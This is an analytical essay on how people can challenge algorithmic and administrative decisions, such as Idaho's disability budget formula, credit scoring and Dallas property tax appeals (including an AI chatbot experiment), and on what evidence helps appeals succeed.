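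The formula was mostly addition and subtraction. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of K.C., a woman whose calculation started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving $30,167.94 before other adjustments. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but K.C. could not tell from her own record whether $3,190.68 was the right amount to subtract.

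That depended on how the state had built the formula. The state began with 3,512 participant records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had ID numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, or missing or absurd entries, such as a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number, and these underrepresented one region. The state knew it should recalculate the formula every year but hadn't done so, and it had never checked how many people were getting too little. Its staff estimated that the formula gave an inadequate budget to up to 10 or 15 percent of participants, which is as many as 360 to 540 people in a programme of about 3,600.

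The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound formula, and that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The court answered that known errors suggest unknown ones, and that hundreds of participants could have inadequate budgets even if the average participant did not. The court's second answer is stronger than its first, because a careful analyst should discard bad records, and doing so causes harm mainly when those records differ from the rest, as the missing region suggests they did.

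In March 2016 the court held that the formula violated participants' constitutional right to due process because it was unreliable enough to deprive them of their benefits arbitrarily. A participant could not have won that ruling using only her own assessment form.

The court had stopped the cuts before the disclosure, because the state's notices hadn't explained why budgets fell. It restored the plaintiffs' old budgets and later extended the order to everyone in the programme. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that represents the participants, said the extension would restore over $16 million in assistance (*Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*).

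People got their money back because the state had explained too little, while the evidence about the formula led the court to order a better one. The state has apparently still not introduced a fair system, despite a 2016 settlement, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, last updated in November 2025. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

### Teachers in Houston and a sentence in Wisconsin

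Teachers in Houston had a problem similar to K.C.'s. From 2011 the school district licensed EVAAS, a proprietary system from the software company SAS that compares students' test results with the state average for their grade or course, according to Courthouse News. A teacher who knew all her students' marks still couldn't check her score, because it also depended on other students' results. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the scores counted for a significant part of a teacher's evaluation, and that the district could dismiss teachers over their evaluations.

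The local union and six teachers sued in 2014. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) notes that no court in that circuit had yet considered the use of private algorithms to dismiss teachers. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which is not a neutral source, described the ruling as a huge victory and said the judge saw a threat to teachers' employment rights. The district settled that October. It agreed to restrict its use of the scores, set up a panel that included teachers to advise on appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the AFT. These terms don't establish whether any particular score was wrong.

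Eric Loomis had less information than the challengers in Idaho, and he lost. He could check his own COMPAS answers but not how they were weighted. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of his risk score in sentencing, although Stewart reports that the court recognised the system's opacity as a serious problem. Disclosure was not the only difference between the two cases. Idaho's formula set the budget, whereas a judge saw Loomis's score before choosing his sentence, so even a proven fault in COMPAS might not have changed the result.

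### Who can use a formula

The main EU ruling on general logic arose after an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known as CK. It refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had automatically assessed her as unable to pay. The agency told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and it supplied a score that suggested very good credit. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The agency added nothing, the City of Vienna declined to enforce the court's decision, and CK took the city to court.

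The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The list also included other scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, someone good with numbers could recompute CK's score and check whether the agency used that formula for everyone. The court wanted this check because it saw clear signs that the agency's explanation was untrue.

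The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the agency must explain to CK, concisely and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The agency must also explain why the score it gave her differed from the assessment it gave the phone company. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision.

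A plain-language summary seems right for most people. In the British credit experiment, even a short decision rule made participants worse at catching errors, and a scoring formula is much harder to read. But CK can't check such a summary. If the agency misdescribes its own system, she needs something like the expert's list, and someone who can use it, to prove that. The ruling came more than five years after the Austrian court's decision, and it did not settle whether CK could afford the phone.

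Lawyers struggle with this material too. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in US public defence, which represents criminal defendants who can't afford a lawyer. They asked about forensic software such as facial recognition and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. All the public defenders called expert witnesses crucial, because somebody had to explain the software to judges and jurors. Experts were hard to find, since many of them work for the government or for the companies that make the software. Sometimes experts had little to examine, as when one interviewee asked a company for its bug reports and learned that it had none.

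Several defenders said they were close to properly examining the software when the prosecution withdrew the evidence or offered a better plea deal. This helps the client, but later defendants still don't learn whether the software works. It also suggests that a right to inspect a system can help people even when the inspection would have found no fault, because the organisation may prefer to concede. Jin and Salehi did not interview prosecutors or software companies, who might explain the withdrawals differently.

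In Idaho, almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian, and a service coordinator said that most of her clients couldn't read the budget notice. The court held that an explanation would mean little to someone who had to appeal alone. It ordered the state to plan how every participant would get a competent helper before the state confirmed a cut.

A model's general logic is most useful to groups, partly because examining it is expensive. The court awarded the Idaho lawyers $400,234 in fees for about four years of work, and said that understanding the formula had been crucial to their arguments. That is about $111 for each of the 3,600 participants. Few people could spend $400,000 to dispute one budget of perhaps $30,000.

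### Error rates and comparable cases

An overall error rate is of little use to Aisha because the rate can differ widely between groups of applicants. In an invented example, 20 percent of her bank's refusals are wrong, but the figure is 12 percent for refused applicants with long credit histories and 44 percent for the quarter with short ones. If Aisha's history is short, the 44 percent error rate is a strong reason to review her case, but not enough to overturn the refusal, which is still more likely to be right than wrong.

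The bank may not know these figures. It sees who defaults among the people it lends to, but not whether those it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them or look at how they repaid other lenders. Idaho had an indicator that was easier to obtain. Before the state abolished its reconsideration process, staff had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. That rate can't be applied to everyone, since people with inadequate budgets were presumably more likely to ask for reconsideration, but it was reason enough for the state to test its formula.

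A published error rate may also come from tests under easier conditions than those in the contested case. According to Jin and Salehi, one defender had seen no study of how a widely used gunshot detector performs in big cities, where tall buildings and traffic noise might interfere with it. Another thought that developers had tested DNA software on simpler mixtures than those in real cases.

An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. If a facial recognition system returns ten candidates and the right person is among them, the developer could count that as a success, even though the other nine are innocent. Even a system that wrongly matched only 0.001 percent of faces would produce about 100 false matches if the police searched ten million. The defenders worried that jurors would dismiss such a rate as negligible.

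Comparable cases can reveal faults that an error rate doesn't show. Stewart describes how the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a US regulator, showed that hiring software used by iTutorGroup filtered out applicants over 55. The company settled for $365,000. A rejected applicant of 58 would have seen only the rejection, and perhaps a plausible reason for it, and would have needed the results of many other applicants to see the pattern.

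Aisha can't demand her neighbours' credit files. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union required the agency to give protected information about other people to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much of it to disclose. A bank could also publish anonymous summaries, such as how often it approved people with ratios between 25 and 35 percent. If it approved 97 percent of them, Aisha would have good reason to ask what was different about her, and might find the car loan.

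### When equally good models disagree

A model with a respectable error rate can still be unreliable about a particular person, because equally accurate models can disagree about that person, a problem known as predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues formalize this as a theorem about the chance of error.

Suppose the bank trains 100 such models by the same process, and 30 would approve Aisha while 70 would refuse her. Whichever decision her true chance of repaying justifies, at least 30 models are wrong about her, so

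chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong about Aisha ≥ min(0.30, 0.70) = 0.30

The theorem assumes the data on Aisha is accurate, so it doesn't apply while the car loan is still in her file. It also assumes the bank's model is a random draw from the same process as the others, which the bank could dispute if it had good reason to trust that model more. And the bank has to sample the 100 models without regard to her case, since otherwise it could pick ones that produce the same decision.

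The 0.30 is an estimate from only 100 models, so the true figure could easily be 9 percentage points higher or lower. The method also tends to underestimate. If the models were split evenly, the smaller group in a sample of 100 would average about 46 instead of 50.

The chance of error of at least 30 percent applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what it decided, so it isn't the chance that Aisha's refusal was wrong. She already knows that her bank's model refused her, and that refusal is wrong only if approval was correct. Counting models doesn't give the probability that approval was correct, whether they split 35 to 65 or any other way.

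Agreement among the models proves little either. If none of the 100 uses rent as an input, they could all refuse Aisha for the same bad reason, in which case the theorem's minimum would be zero.

A split between the models is still useful to a reviewer, especially one who knows how far apart their estimates are. Suppose the bank approves anyone with more than a 90 percent chance of repaying. If the models' estimates for Aisha range from 88 to 92 percent, she is a borderline case under all of them. If they range from 60 to 98 percent, the bank's data provides very little information about people like her, and the reviewer should look for other evidence, such as her rent receipts.

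Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that organisations report this kind of disagreement to the person affected. The spread of the estimates is worth reporting too. Aisha can't work out either for herself, because only the bank has the data to train the models.

### What 168 court cases show about access

Stewart provides the broadest evidence on whether people who can examine a system win their challenges. The survey covers 168 cases from 2012 to 2025, mostly in the United States, of which 120 had ended. A claimant had full access if they obtained their data, the system's outputs, and either its logic or enough comparable cases to argue what should have happened. Partial access meant outputs or visible patterns without the data or logic behind them.

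| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Claimants with some access to the evidence won 101 of 109 cases, and those without it won 1 of 11. The one exception was a group of Californians locked out of unemployment benefits, whom the state reinstated after a public outcry. The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Four claimants received detailed explanations but no access to the evidence, and all four lost.

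These numbers are less reliable than they look. The published list shows 94 wins in 101 cases with access and 1 win in 14 cases without it, which doesn't match the table. Stewart's text also names three cases that failed despite access, but the list records all three as having no access. The gap in success rates is very large on either count, so these discrepancies matter less than how the cases got into the survey.

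Stewart acknowledges that the gap almost certainly reflects selection and does not claim that access causes success. In a hypothetical example, 100 people get access to a system, 60 find nothing wrong and drop their claims, and 38 of the other 40 win. A survey of finished court cases could show a 95 percent success rate, although only 38 percent of the people with access won. Lawyers also turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong.

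Some of the result may come from how the cases were coded. Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same answer on access in 47. This shows consistency, but not that another person would have agreed. In borderline cases, Stewart coded claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalises people over 50, and as having none if they could say only that the system was biased. People with good cases are more likely to have specific claims, so "access" may partly measure the strength of the case.

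In some cases, the claimant was fighting for access itself. The list records CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet as a success with full access, although she had spent years trying to get an explanation and the ruling didn't get her a phone contract. The survey defines success as a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000, none of which requires anyone to reverse the original decision.

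The six failures with full access, which are the platform cases Stewart attributes to Section 230, have their own problems. The prominent ones concerned harmful content that platforms recommended, not users trying to get a post or account restored. The "full access" label is also doubtful. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, for example, the Supreme Court ruled on whether the complaint stated a valid claim, which normally happens before plaintiffs can demand internal documents.

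The survey is consistent with the idea that people who can't examine a system rarely win in court. But it can't be used to estimate how many more refusals a bank would reverse if it disclosed its model's general logic, and most people in Aisha's position never go to court.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Organisations often withhold a model's general logic, claiming it is a trade secret. The argument has some force for a credit agency, which sells scores and could lose business if a rival copied its formula. It is much weaker for Idaho's budget formula, because the state has no competitors. A *Declaratory judgment* in the Idaho case allows participants to inspect and copy materials including the state's budget models, software, underlying data and training manuals for assessors.

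A harder question in Idaho was how to handle confidential material that belonged to a publisher. Assessors scored each person's abilities and behaviour in a copyrighted booklet, then copied the totals by hand from about 17 pages onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers but couldn't copy them, and the state wouldn't allow the booklet at appeal hearings. The publisher feared lost sales and said that secrecy stopped people from preparing for the test.

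The US District Court for the District of Idaho found that this made it impossible to prove a scoring error. It suggested releasing only the scoring pages and worksheets, under an order restricting their use. The later settlement went further and let participants copy all of their own assessment material, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. Idaho also considered a different assessment tool, used in 20 states, whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual. A judge ruled that policy unconstitutional too, the ACLU of Idaho reports. An agency that buys such a tool should therefore determine what it can show people before it signs the contract.

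The Court of Justice of the European Union held that an organisation claiming secrecy must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and may then release all, some or none of it. The Court of Justice also ruled that EU law doesn't permit a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. At least somebody independent then checks the claim of secrecy. But if the judge keeps the formula confidential, CK can't point out what is wrong with it, and the judge may not notice.

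Showing the material to the person's expert under a confidentiality agreement avoids that problem, provided the agreement lets the expert tell the reviewer what they find. A technology law specialist told Jin and Salehi about agreements that, read strictly, would have barred an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's consent. An agreement should still stop the expert from publishing or selling what they learn.

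Disclosing a model's logic could also help people game it. Someone who knows how many points each answer on a care assessment is worth could more easily exaggerate their needs. As with what-if queries, this risk is smaller where the organisation can check what people tell it, as a bank can with debt payments. Idaho's assessors also examined medical records and spoke to a relative or guardian, which limits exaggeration without keeping the scoring secret.

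Stewart notes that US housing groups have sent out testers with matched applications since 1968 to detect discrimination, and that the feared gaming never appeared. This supports allowing what-if queries more than it supports publishing a formula, because a tester learns whether race mattered, not how to score well. For fraud detection systems, where some of the people asking are trying to evade detection, Stewart proposes that a licensed representative examine the system on the person's behalf. A bank could also let such a representative examine its full model, while giving every refused applicant a plain account of the main factors and the error rates for people like them.

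## Helping people turn information into a filed challenge

By now Aisha may know about the car loan, the 40 percent rule and the bank's error rate for people with short credit histories. But the bank has nothing to review until she files a challenge, and many people in her position never file one.

Property tax appeals in Dallas County, Texas, provide the best field evidence on this step. In three experiments, researchers randomly chose which homeowners got help, then used public records to see who appealed. Two of the experiments also looked up who won.

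### How Dallas County values a home

The county taxes homes on their estimated market value. Dallas Central Appraisal District's *2025 Mass Appraisal Report* (2025) lists about 680,000 residential properties and 45 residential appraisers, which is roughly 15,000 properties each. A formula therefore does most of the work:

market value = land value + (replacement cost × neighbourhood factor − depreciation)

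The district sets the neighbourhood factor so that, on average, the formula's values match recent sale prices for homes of the same class in the area. It then applies the factor to similar homes that haven't sold. In an invented example, a house would cost $250,000 to rebuild, has a factor of 1.1, has lost $55,000 to age and wear, and sits on an $80,000 plot. The district would value it at $300,000.

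Appraisers rarely see the inside of a house. In 2025, 89 percent of residential reappraisals relied on tools such as aerial photographs instead of a visit, according to Dallas Central Appraisal District's *Annual Report* (2025). Even on a visit, appraisers usually look only at the exterior and assume the interior is in similar condition. An owner with a ruined kitchen therefore knows something relevant that the formula leaves out, as Aisha does about her rent. Other owners find that the record lists the wrong number of bedrooms, or that a similar house nearby sold for less. The district calls owners one of its best sources for finding incorrect data and reports that correction requests increased as it put more information online.

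The comparison with Aisha's bank has limits. The formula is much simpler than most AI systems, and appraisers review its values before the district issues them. The district can also settle an appeal by taking $10,000 off a valuation, whereas a bank usually has to approve or refuse an application.

A bigger problem is that a reduction doesn't prove the original value was wrong. *My Taxes Are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2020) found that some owners appeal even when the district has valued their home below an independent estimate. When the researchers asked owners why they would or wouldn't appeal, 56 percent mentioned that their taxes were too high. The Dallas experiments are therefore better evidence about what gets people to file than about whether errors get corrected.

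### Why few people use a free appeal

An appeal costs nothing, needs only a simple form and can't increase the tax. Owners have about a month to file. The district may offer a settlement by email or phone, and if the two sides can't agree, a review board holds a hearing. In 2020, about 70 percent of owners who appealed without an agent won a reduction, which saved them an average of $485 in the first year. But only 8.4 percent of owners appealed this way, and another 8.4 percent used an agent. The appeal rate was 42 percent for homes worth more than $500,000 and 8.9 percent for those worth less than $100,000.

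Nathan and colleagues tested whether practical help would get more people to appeal. In May 2020 they selected 78,462 households that had not yet appealed. For each household, they had found a similar home that had recently sold for 5 to 20 percent less than the district's valuation of the household's home. Some households, chosen at random, received no letter. Others received a basic letter that directed them to step-by-step filing instructions.

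The rest received a fuller letter, which added a ready-made argument laid out as it would look on the form, with a tick next to "Value is over market value", the price of the similar home, and a note giving that home's address and sale date. The letter also explained that owners didn't need an agent, might get an offer without a hearing, and risked nothing by missing a hearing.

Among households that received no letter, 8.7 percent appealed by themselves. The basic letter raised this by 1.8 percentage points and the fuller letter by 3.5. The researchers estimate that only about 70 percent of recipients read their letter, so the fuller letter's effect on people who read it was probably closer to 5 points.

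The basic letter also reminded people that they could appeal but had only half the effect, so the fuller letter's additional content mattered. That content combined evidence with reassurance about hearings, and the experiment can't show which mattered more. Some people clearly used the evidence. In online appeals where owners stated what their home was worth, about 3 percent of those without a letter gave almost exactly the figure the researchers would have suggested, compared with about 19 percent of those who received the fuller letter.

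Even so, roughly seven out of eight households sent the fuller letter did not appeal on their own. Some never opened it, but many others must have read an argument they could have used and not acted on it.

Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024), in *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, express the decision as a comparison. A person appeals if

chance of success × saving if successful > cost of appealing

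Filing a challenge takes time, causes stress and requires effort to work out what to do. Someone who doesn't know that appeals exist effectively can't file one.

Nathan and colleagues estimated this cost in dollars using a Texas rule that limits increases in the taxable value of a person's main home to 10 percent a year. If the district's valuation is above the limit, a small reduction saves the owner nothing that year. By comparing owners just below and just above the limit, they found that having $100 less to gain lowered the appeal rate by 2.1 percentage points. The fuller letter therefore affected its readers' appeal rate about as much as $232 in extra savings would have.

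A cost of $232 is high for a free appeal, since the average appeal, successful or not, saved $338. An owner with a 50 percent chance of saving $400 can expect to gain $200, which is less than that cost. The estimate is rough, though. The letter left people with some of the work, so the full cost may be higher. The letter may also have convinced some owners that they would win, so part of its effect may have come from raising their expected gain rather than lowering the cost.

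A mortgage is worth far more than $232 to Aisha, so paperwork is less likely to stop her than to stop someone like CK, whose phone contract cost €10 a month. For small decisions, a form that takes an evening could prevent most challenges, no matter how good the explanation is.

### Telling people what they could gain

*Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025) tested whether people appeal more when they expect to save more, or when they learn that others appeal. The researchers surveyed 3,681 Dallas homeowners in the weeks before the 2022 appeal deadline. Participants guessed how much owners of similar homes saved by appealing, how many of those owners appealed, and how many of the richest 1 percent did. The researchers randomly chose which correct answers each person saw, and gave everyone filing instructions at the end.

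Each additional $100 that people expected to save raised their chance of appealing by 1.3 percentage points. An alternative estimate that uses all the participants is about half as large. Learning how many other people appealed had no detectable effect, whether those people were the richest 1 percent or owners of similar homes. Of the 84 experts whom the researchers asked for predictions, 76 percent had expected a higher appeal rate among owners of similar homes to encourage people to appeal. A line in Aisha's letter such as "thousands of our customers ask for a review" may therefore have little effect.

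Telling people what they stand to gain doesn't always increase filing, though. Participants overestimated the savings by $591 on average, so the correct figure often lowered their expectations. They adjusted their expected savings by about 40 cents for each dollar of error. On a rough calculation, someone with the average overestimate would expect to save about $230 less and would be 3 percentage points less likely to appeal. That could be a good result if it spares people a pointless appeal, but an organisation that judged its notice only by the filing rate would count it as a failure.

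Information about other people can also discourage appeals. In another Dallas experiment, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2024) found that owners were less likely to appeal if they believed that the average household paid a higher tax rate. This supports the worry that people who feel fairly treated may not look for mistakes, although the experiment concerned other people's taxes, not the fairness of the valuation process. A bank whose refusal letters repeatedly assure applicants that its system is careful and impartial might get fewer challenges without making fewer errors.

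### What a chatbot adds

*Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior*, the preregistration for a 2026 experiment, describes a plan to mail 45,200 Dallas households a postcard with a link to a website about appealing. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, report the results for the 645 households that took part. The website gave all of them personalised information, filing instructions and supporting evidence. It also gave a random half access to an AI chatbot that answered questions and advised them on their case.

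Of the households with the chatbot, 78 percent started a conversation. The chatbot raised the share that appealed without a human agent from 41.4 percent, with the website alone, to 50.5 percent. Because the sample was small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percentage points. Nearly six in ten households with only the website did not appeal by themselves, although they had responded to the postcard and had the data, instructions and evidence in front of them. Some may have sensibly concluded that they had little to gain.

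Records of clicks and conversations suggest that the chatbot helped people evaluate the information and act on it. One example, from a land taxation wiki's summary of *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia, Simon and Zentner, 2026), is deciding which nearby homes best supported an owner's case. According to the summary, people with the chatbot spent about 17 minutes on the site, compared with 12 for those without it, and were more likely to upload their own evidence. Aisha might ask such a chatbot whether the car lender's letter is enough or she should also enclose her bank statements.

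Relative to the starting rate, the fuller letter in 2020 had a larger effect than the chatbot. The letter added about 5 percentage points to a rate of 8.7 percent among ordinary households, while the chatbot added 9 points to a rate of 41.4 percent among people who had already sought out the website. The summary describes the chatbot's effect as nearly double the letter's, which makes the chatbot sound better than the evidence warrants.

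The chatbot's effect was smaller for homeowners who had less education, owned cheaper homes or belonged to an ethnic minority. The estimates of these differences are imprecise, and the researchers treat them as suggestive evidence that the chatbot widened existing gaps. This seems plausible, because a tool that answers questions is most useful to people who know what to ask.

Many people already get this kind of help elsewhere. The wiki's summary cites a survey in which 40 percent of Texas homeowners who had appealed without an agent had used a general AI tool such as ChatGPT. Some households in the comparison group probably did the same, so the experiment may understate how much AI assistance helps compared with none. Researchers built the experiment's chatbot to help homeowners, but a chatbot supplied by Aisha's bank would raise the same conflict of interest as a case worker on the bank's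 payroll.

### Do the extra appeals succeed?

Filing more challenges leads to more corrections only if reviewers accept the additional ones. The table includes an experiment in Indianapolis, where the results were less encouraging than in Dallas.

| Experiment | What people received | Effect on filing | Effect on reductions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2020 | Instructions and a ready-made argument | From 8.7% to 12.2% of households | From 6.8% to 9.4% of households |
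| Dallas, 2022 | Correct figures for likely savings | +1.3 points per extra $100 expected | Similar |
| Dallas, 2022 | Other people's appeal rates | None detected | None detected |
| Dallas, 2026 | A chatbot, on top of instructions and evidence | From 41.4% to 50.5% of households | No result in the abstract |
| Indianapolis | Information on savings, alone or with a guide and insurance | Increase | Increase only for non-minority homeowners |

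For every 1,000 fuller letters sent in the 2020 experiment, about 35 more households appealed and 26 more won a reduction. About 75 percent of these extra appeals succeeded, compared with 78 percent of appeals by households that got no letter. Most of the extra appeals therefore had merit, at least by the district's standards.

The preregistration for *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz, 2026) lists the success of appeals as an outcome the researchers could examine, but the paper's abstract reports results only for filing. The chatbot might raise the success rate by helping people choose stronger evidence, or lower it by persuading people with weak cases to appeal.

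In Indianapolis, Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon randomly gave some homeowners information about the average savings from a tax appeal. Others also received a step-by-step guide, and a third group received the guide and insurance that paid them if their appeal reduced their tax by less than $75. Before the experiment, only 40 percent of Black and Hispanic homeowners knew that they could appeal, compared with 64 percent of other homeowners. The help greatly increased filing among both minority and non-minority homeowners, but only non-minority homeowners won more reductions as a result.

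The researchers attribute this to discrimination by assessors. A significant gain in only one group is weak evidence by itself that the groups differ, since the other group's gain may be real but too small to detect. But in an experiment they also ran, county assessors who received requests for help with an appeal were less likely to answer minority homeowners, even when the homeowners mentioned evidence, such as a recent appraisal, that their valuation was too high. Helping people file won't correct unequal treatment by the reviewer.

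### What people and their advisers ask for

Interviews may reveal kinds of help that researchers would not think to test in experiments. Yurrita and colleagues asked 21 people what they would want to contest, how they would put their case, and what information they would need if Amsterdam's planned system for detecting illegal holiday rentals flagged them.

Besides an explanation, the participants hoped to talk the decision through with civil servants or an outside adviser such as a lawyer. They also wanted to know who was responsible for what, and to have support in making the challenge, both from the city and from other people in the same position. A letter that only explains a score and gives a postal address for complaints would meet few of these needs.

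Advisers have similar priorities. For *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and challenging a welfare fraud detection system. The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the system's predictions. They wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how a client might feel reading them. The need for sensitivity is easy to overlook in a mortgage refusal, but a letter suggesting that a client has committed fraud could frighten them out of replying.

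Neither study measured whether people who got these things filed more challenges or won more of them. The popularity of the decision rule in the British credit experiment showed that what people ask for can be a poor guide to what helps them file or win. People also misjudge their own future behaviour. In the 2022 Dallas survey, the correlation between saying one would almost surely appeal and actually appealing was only 0.32.

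The two kinds of evidence agree on some points. People ask for guidance on the procedure, and the 2020 letters showed that it increases filing. The counsellors' interest in tools they can question fits the chatbot result. There are good arguments for contact with others in the same position and for a clear statement of who is responsible, but there is no comparable experiment on either.

### What to put in the notice besides the explanation

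Aisha's refusal letter could include a passage like this, next to the table of her data:

> You can challenge this refusal until 30 June by ticking any figure in the table that is wrong and sending this page back, or by calling the number below. Challenging is free and won't affect your credit record. If you have paid off a debt, a letter from the lender or your last three bank statements will be enough for us to check. If your corrected figures meet our rules, we will offer you the mortgage you applied for. The advice service listed below is free and independent of us.

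The tick boxes and the examples of acceptable evidence have the best experimental support, because they serve much the same purpose as the ready-made argument in the 2020 letter. The bank already holds the file, so it can fill in everything except the correction. But a list of figures could steer people towards data errors, so the page also needs a space for facts the bank didn't ask about, such as Aisha's rent.

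The promise about the mortgage shows her what she could gain. The Dallas results suggest that knowing this affects whether people file, and it matters even more in a system like the American one, where correcting a credit report doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider. The bank should make the promise only if it will keep it. If a correction would only lead to another full assessment, the bank should say so in the letter, even if fewer people then reply.

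None of these experiments varied the deadline or tested leaving it out of the notice. The importance of stating it hardly needs testing, since a person who misses the date may lose the right to challenge altogether. When the notice arrives also matters. The 2020 letters reached most households more than three weeks before the deadline, which left time to find documents.

Many owners prefer to have somebody else handle their protest. Tax consultants filed about 79 percent of the protests that the Dallas Central Appraisal District received in 2025, across all types of property. Some agents charge up to half of what they save the owner, and they have little reason to accept a case worth $100. Free advice is therefore most useful when the stakes are small or the person has little money, whether or not having a representative improves the outcome. If the bank also offers a chatbot, it should keep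 the phone number, because the people who gained least from the Dallas chatbot included owners of cheaper homes, who were already among the least likely to appeal.

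## What gets welfare and health insurance decisions reversed

After Aisha sends the page back, a reviewer has to decide whether she is right. Banks publish little about how such reviews turn out, but welfare agencies and US health insurers handle far more challenges and report some of the results, which give a rough idea of what persuades a reviewer. It could be information the organisation gave the person, such as a wrong entry in the file, or evidence the person added, such as a doctor's letter.

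### Why the UK government loses disability benefit appeals

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a UK benefit that helps with the extra costs of a disability. A health professional assesses how well the claimant manages activities such as cooking and washing, and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides how many points to award for each. These decisions are made mainly by people, so they serve here as a comparison for automated ones.

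A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to look at it again (a "mandatory reconsideration"), and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. Claimants won 67 percent of hearings about Personal Independence Payment (PIP) between April and June 2026, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). They won 46 percent of hearings about Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work, and 45 percent of those about Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. A minister told Parliament that the PIP rate had hardly changed since 2021, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2025).

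Few decisions get as far as a hearing. In UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), DWP reports that tribunals overturned 3 percent of the initial decisions it made between April 2021 and March 2026. This figure doesn't show what share of wrong decisions were corrected, because the other 97 percent include correct awards and refusals as well as an unknown number of mistakes. Many people stop after the reconsideration. *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* shows that only 34 percent of completed reconsiderations of initial decisions led to an appeal, although some of the others presumably ended with DWP giving the claimant what they wanted. Cases at the social security tribunal took an average of 37 weeks.

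The table gives the main reason DWP recorded for each PIP decision that a tribunal overturned. It covers four of the years in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2024), which reproduces another ministerial answer.

| Main recorded reason | 2014 | 2017 | 2020 | 2023, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New documents | 6% | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| The claimant's oral evidence | 75% | 50% | 26% | 37% |
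| A different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 14% | 26% | 58% | 56% |
| Other | 4% | 15% | 11% | 6% |

StreetGuide's *Personal Independence Payment* (2017) reports that in October 2017 a minister named additional evidence from the claimant as the main reason for reversals. This was true at the time, when documents and oral evidence together accounted for 59 percent of reversals. By 2023 their share had fallen to 38 percent, and in most successful appeals the tribunal had interpreted much the same facts differently.

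The Justice Gap's *50,000 benefit decisions overturned without any new evidence* adds that DWP could have obtained the oral evidence that won about 30,000 further appeals. DWP probably could have asked more questions, since its assessors already interview claimants. But a tribunal panel may ask better ones, and some claimants may explain themselves better the second time.

The categories can overlap. DWP took them from the tribunals' decision notices and recorded only one reason per appeal, and it warns that the data is unpublished and should be treated with caution. A panel that believes a claimant because of how she describes her mornings might give its reason as oral evidence, a different view of the same facts, or both.

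The 1 percent for documents probably understates how much documents help, because the table covers only appeals that reached a hearing. DWP conceded before the hearing in 19 percent of appeals against initial decisions, and in 45 percent of appeals that followed a review of an existing award. A convincing letter from a consultant might well have prompted some of those concessions. DWP has also given its officials more time to contact claimants when further evidence might support the claim, so it may now receive some documents earlier that it would once have first seen at a hearing.

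### Knowing what to add

Even when oral evidence wins the appeal, information from DWP can matter because the claimant can learn from it what to talk about. In an invented example, Moira needs 8 points for the daily living part of PIP and gets 6. The assessor gave her none for cooking because she had made pasta the night before. Moira agrees that she made the pasta, but she didn't mention that she then had to lie down for three hours and couldn't have cooked again that day.

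The test in the regulations is whether a person can do an activity safely, repeatedly, to an acceptable standard and in a reasonable time. If Moira learns only that she scored 6 points, she may tell the tribunal about her diagnosis, which nobody disputes. If she also learns that she got no points for cooking, and that "repeatedly" is part of the test, she can see that the three hours are relevant and knows to mention them.

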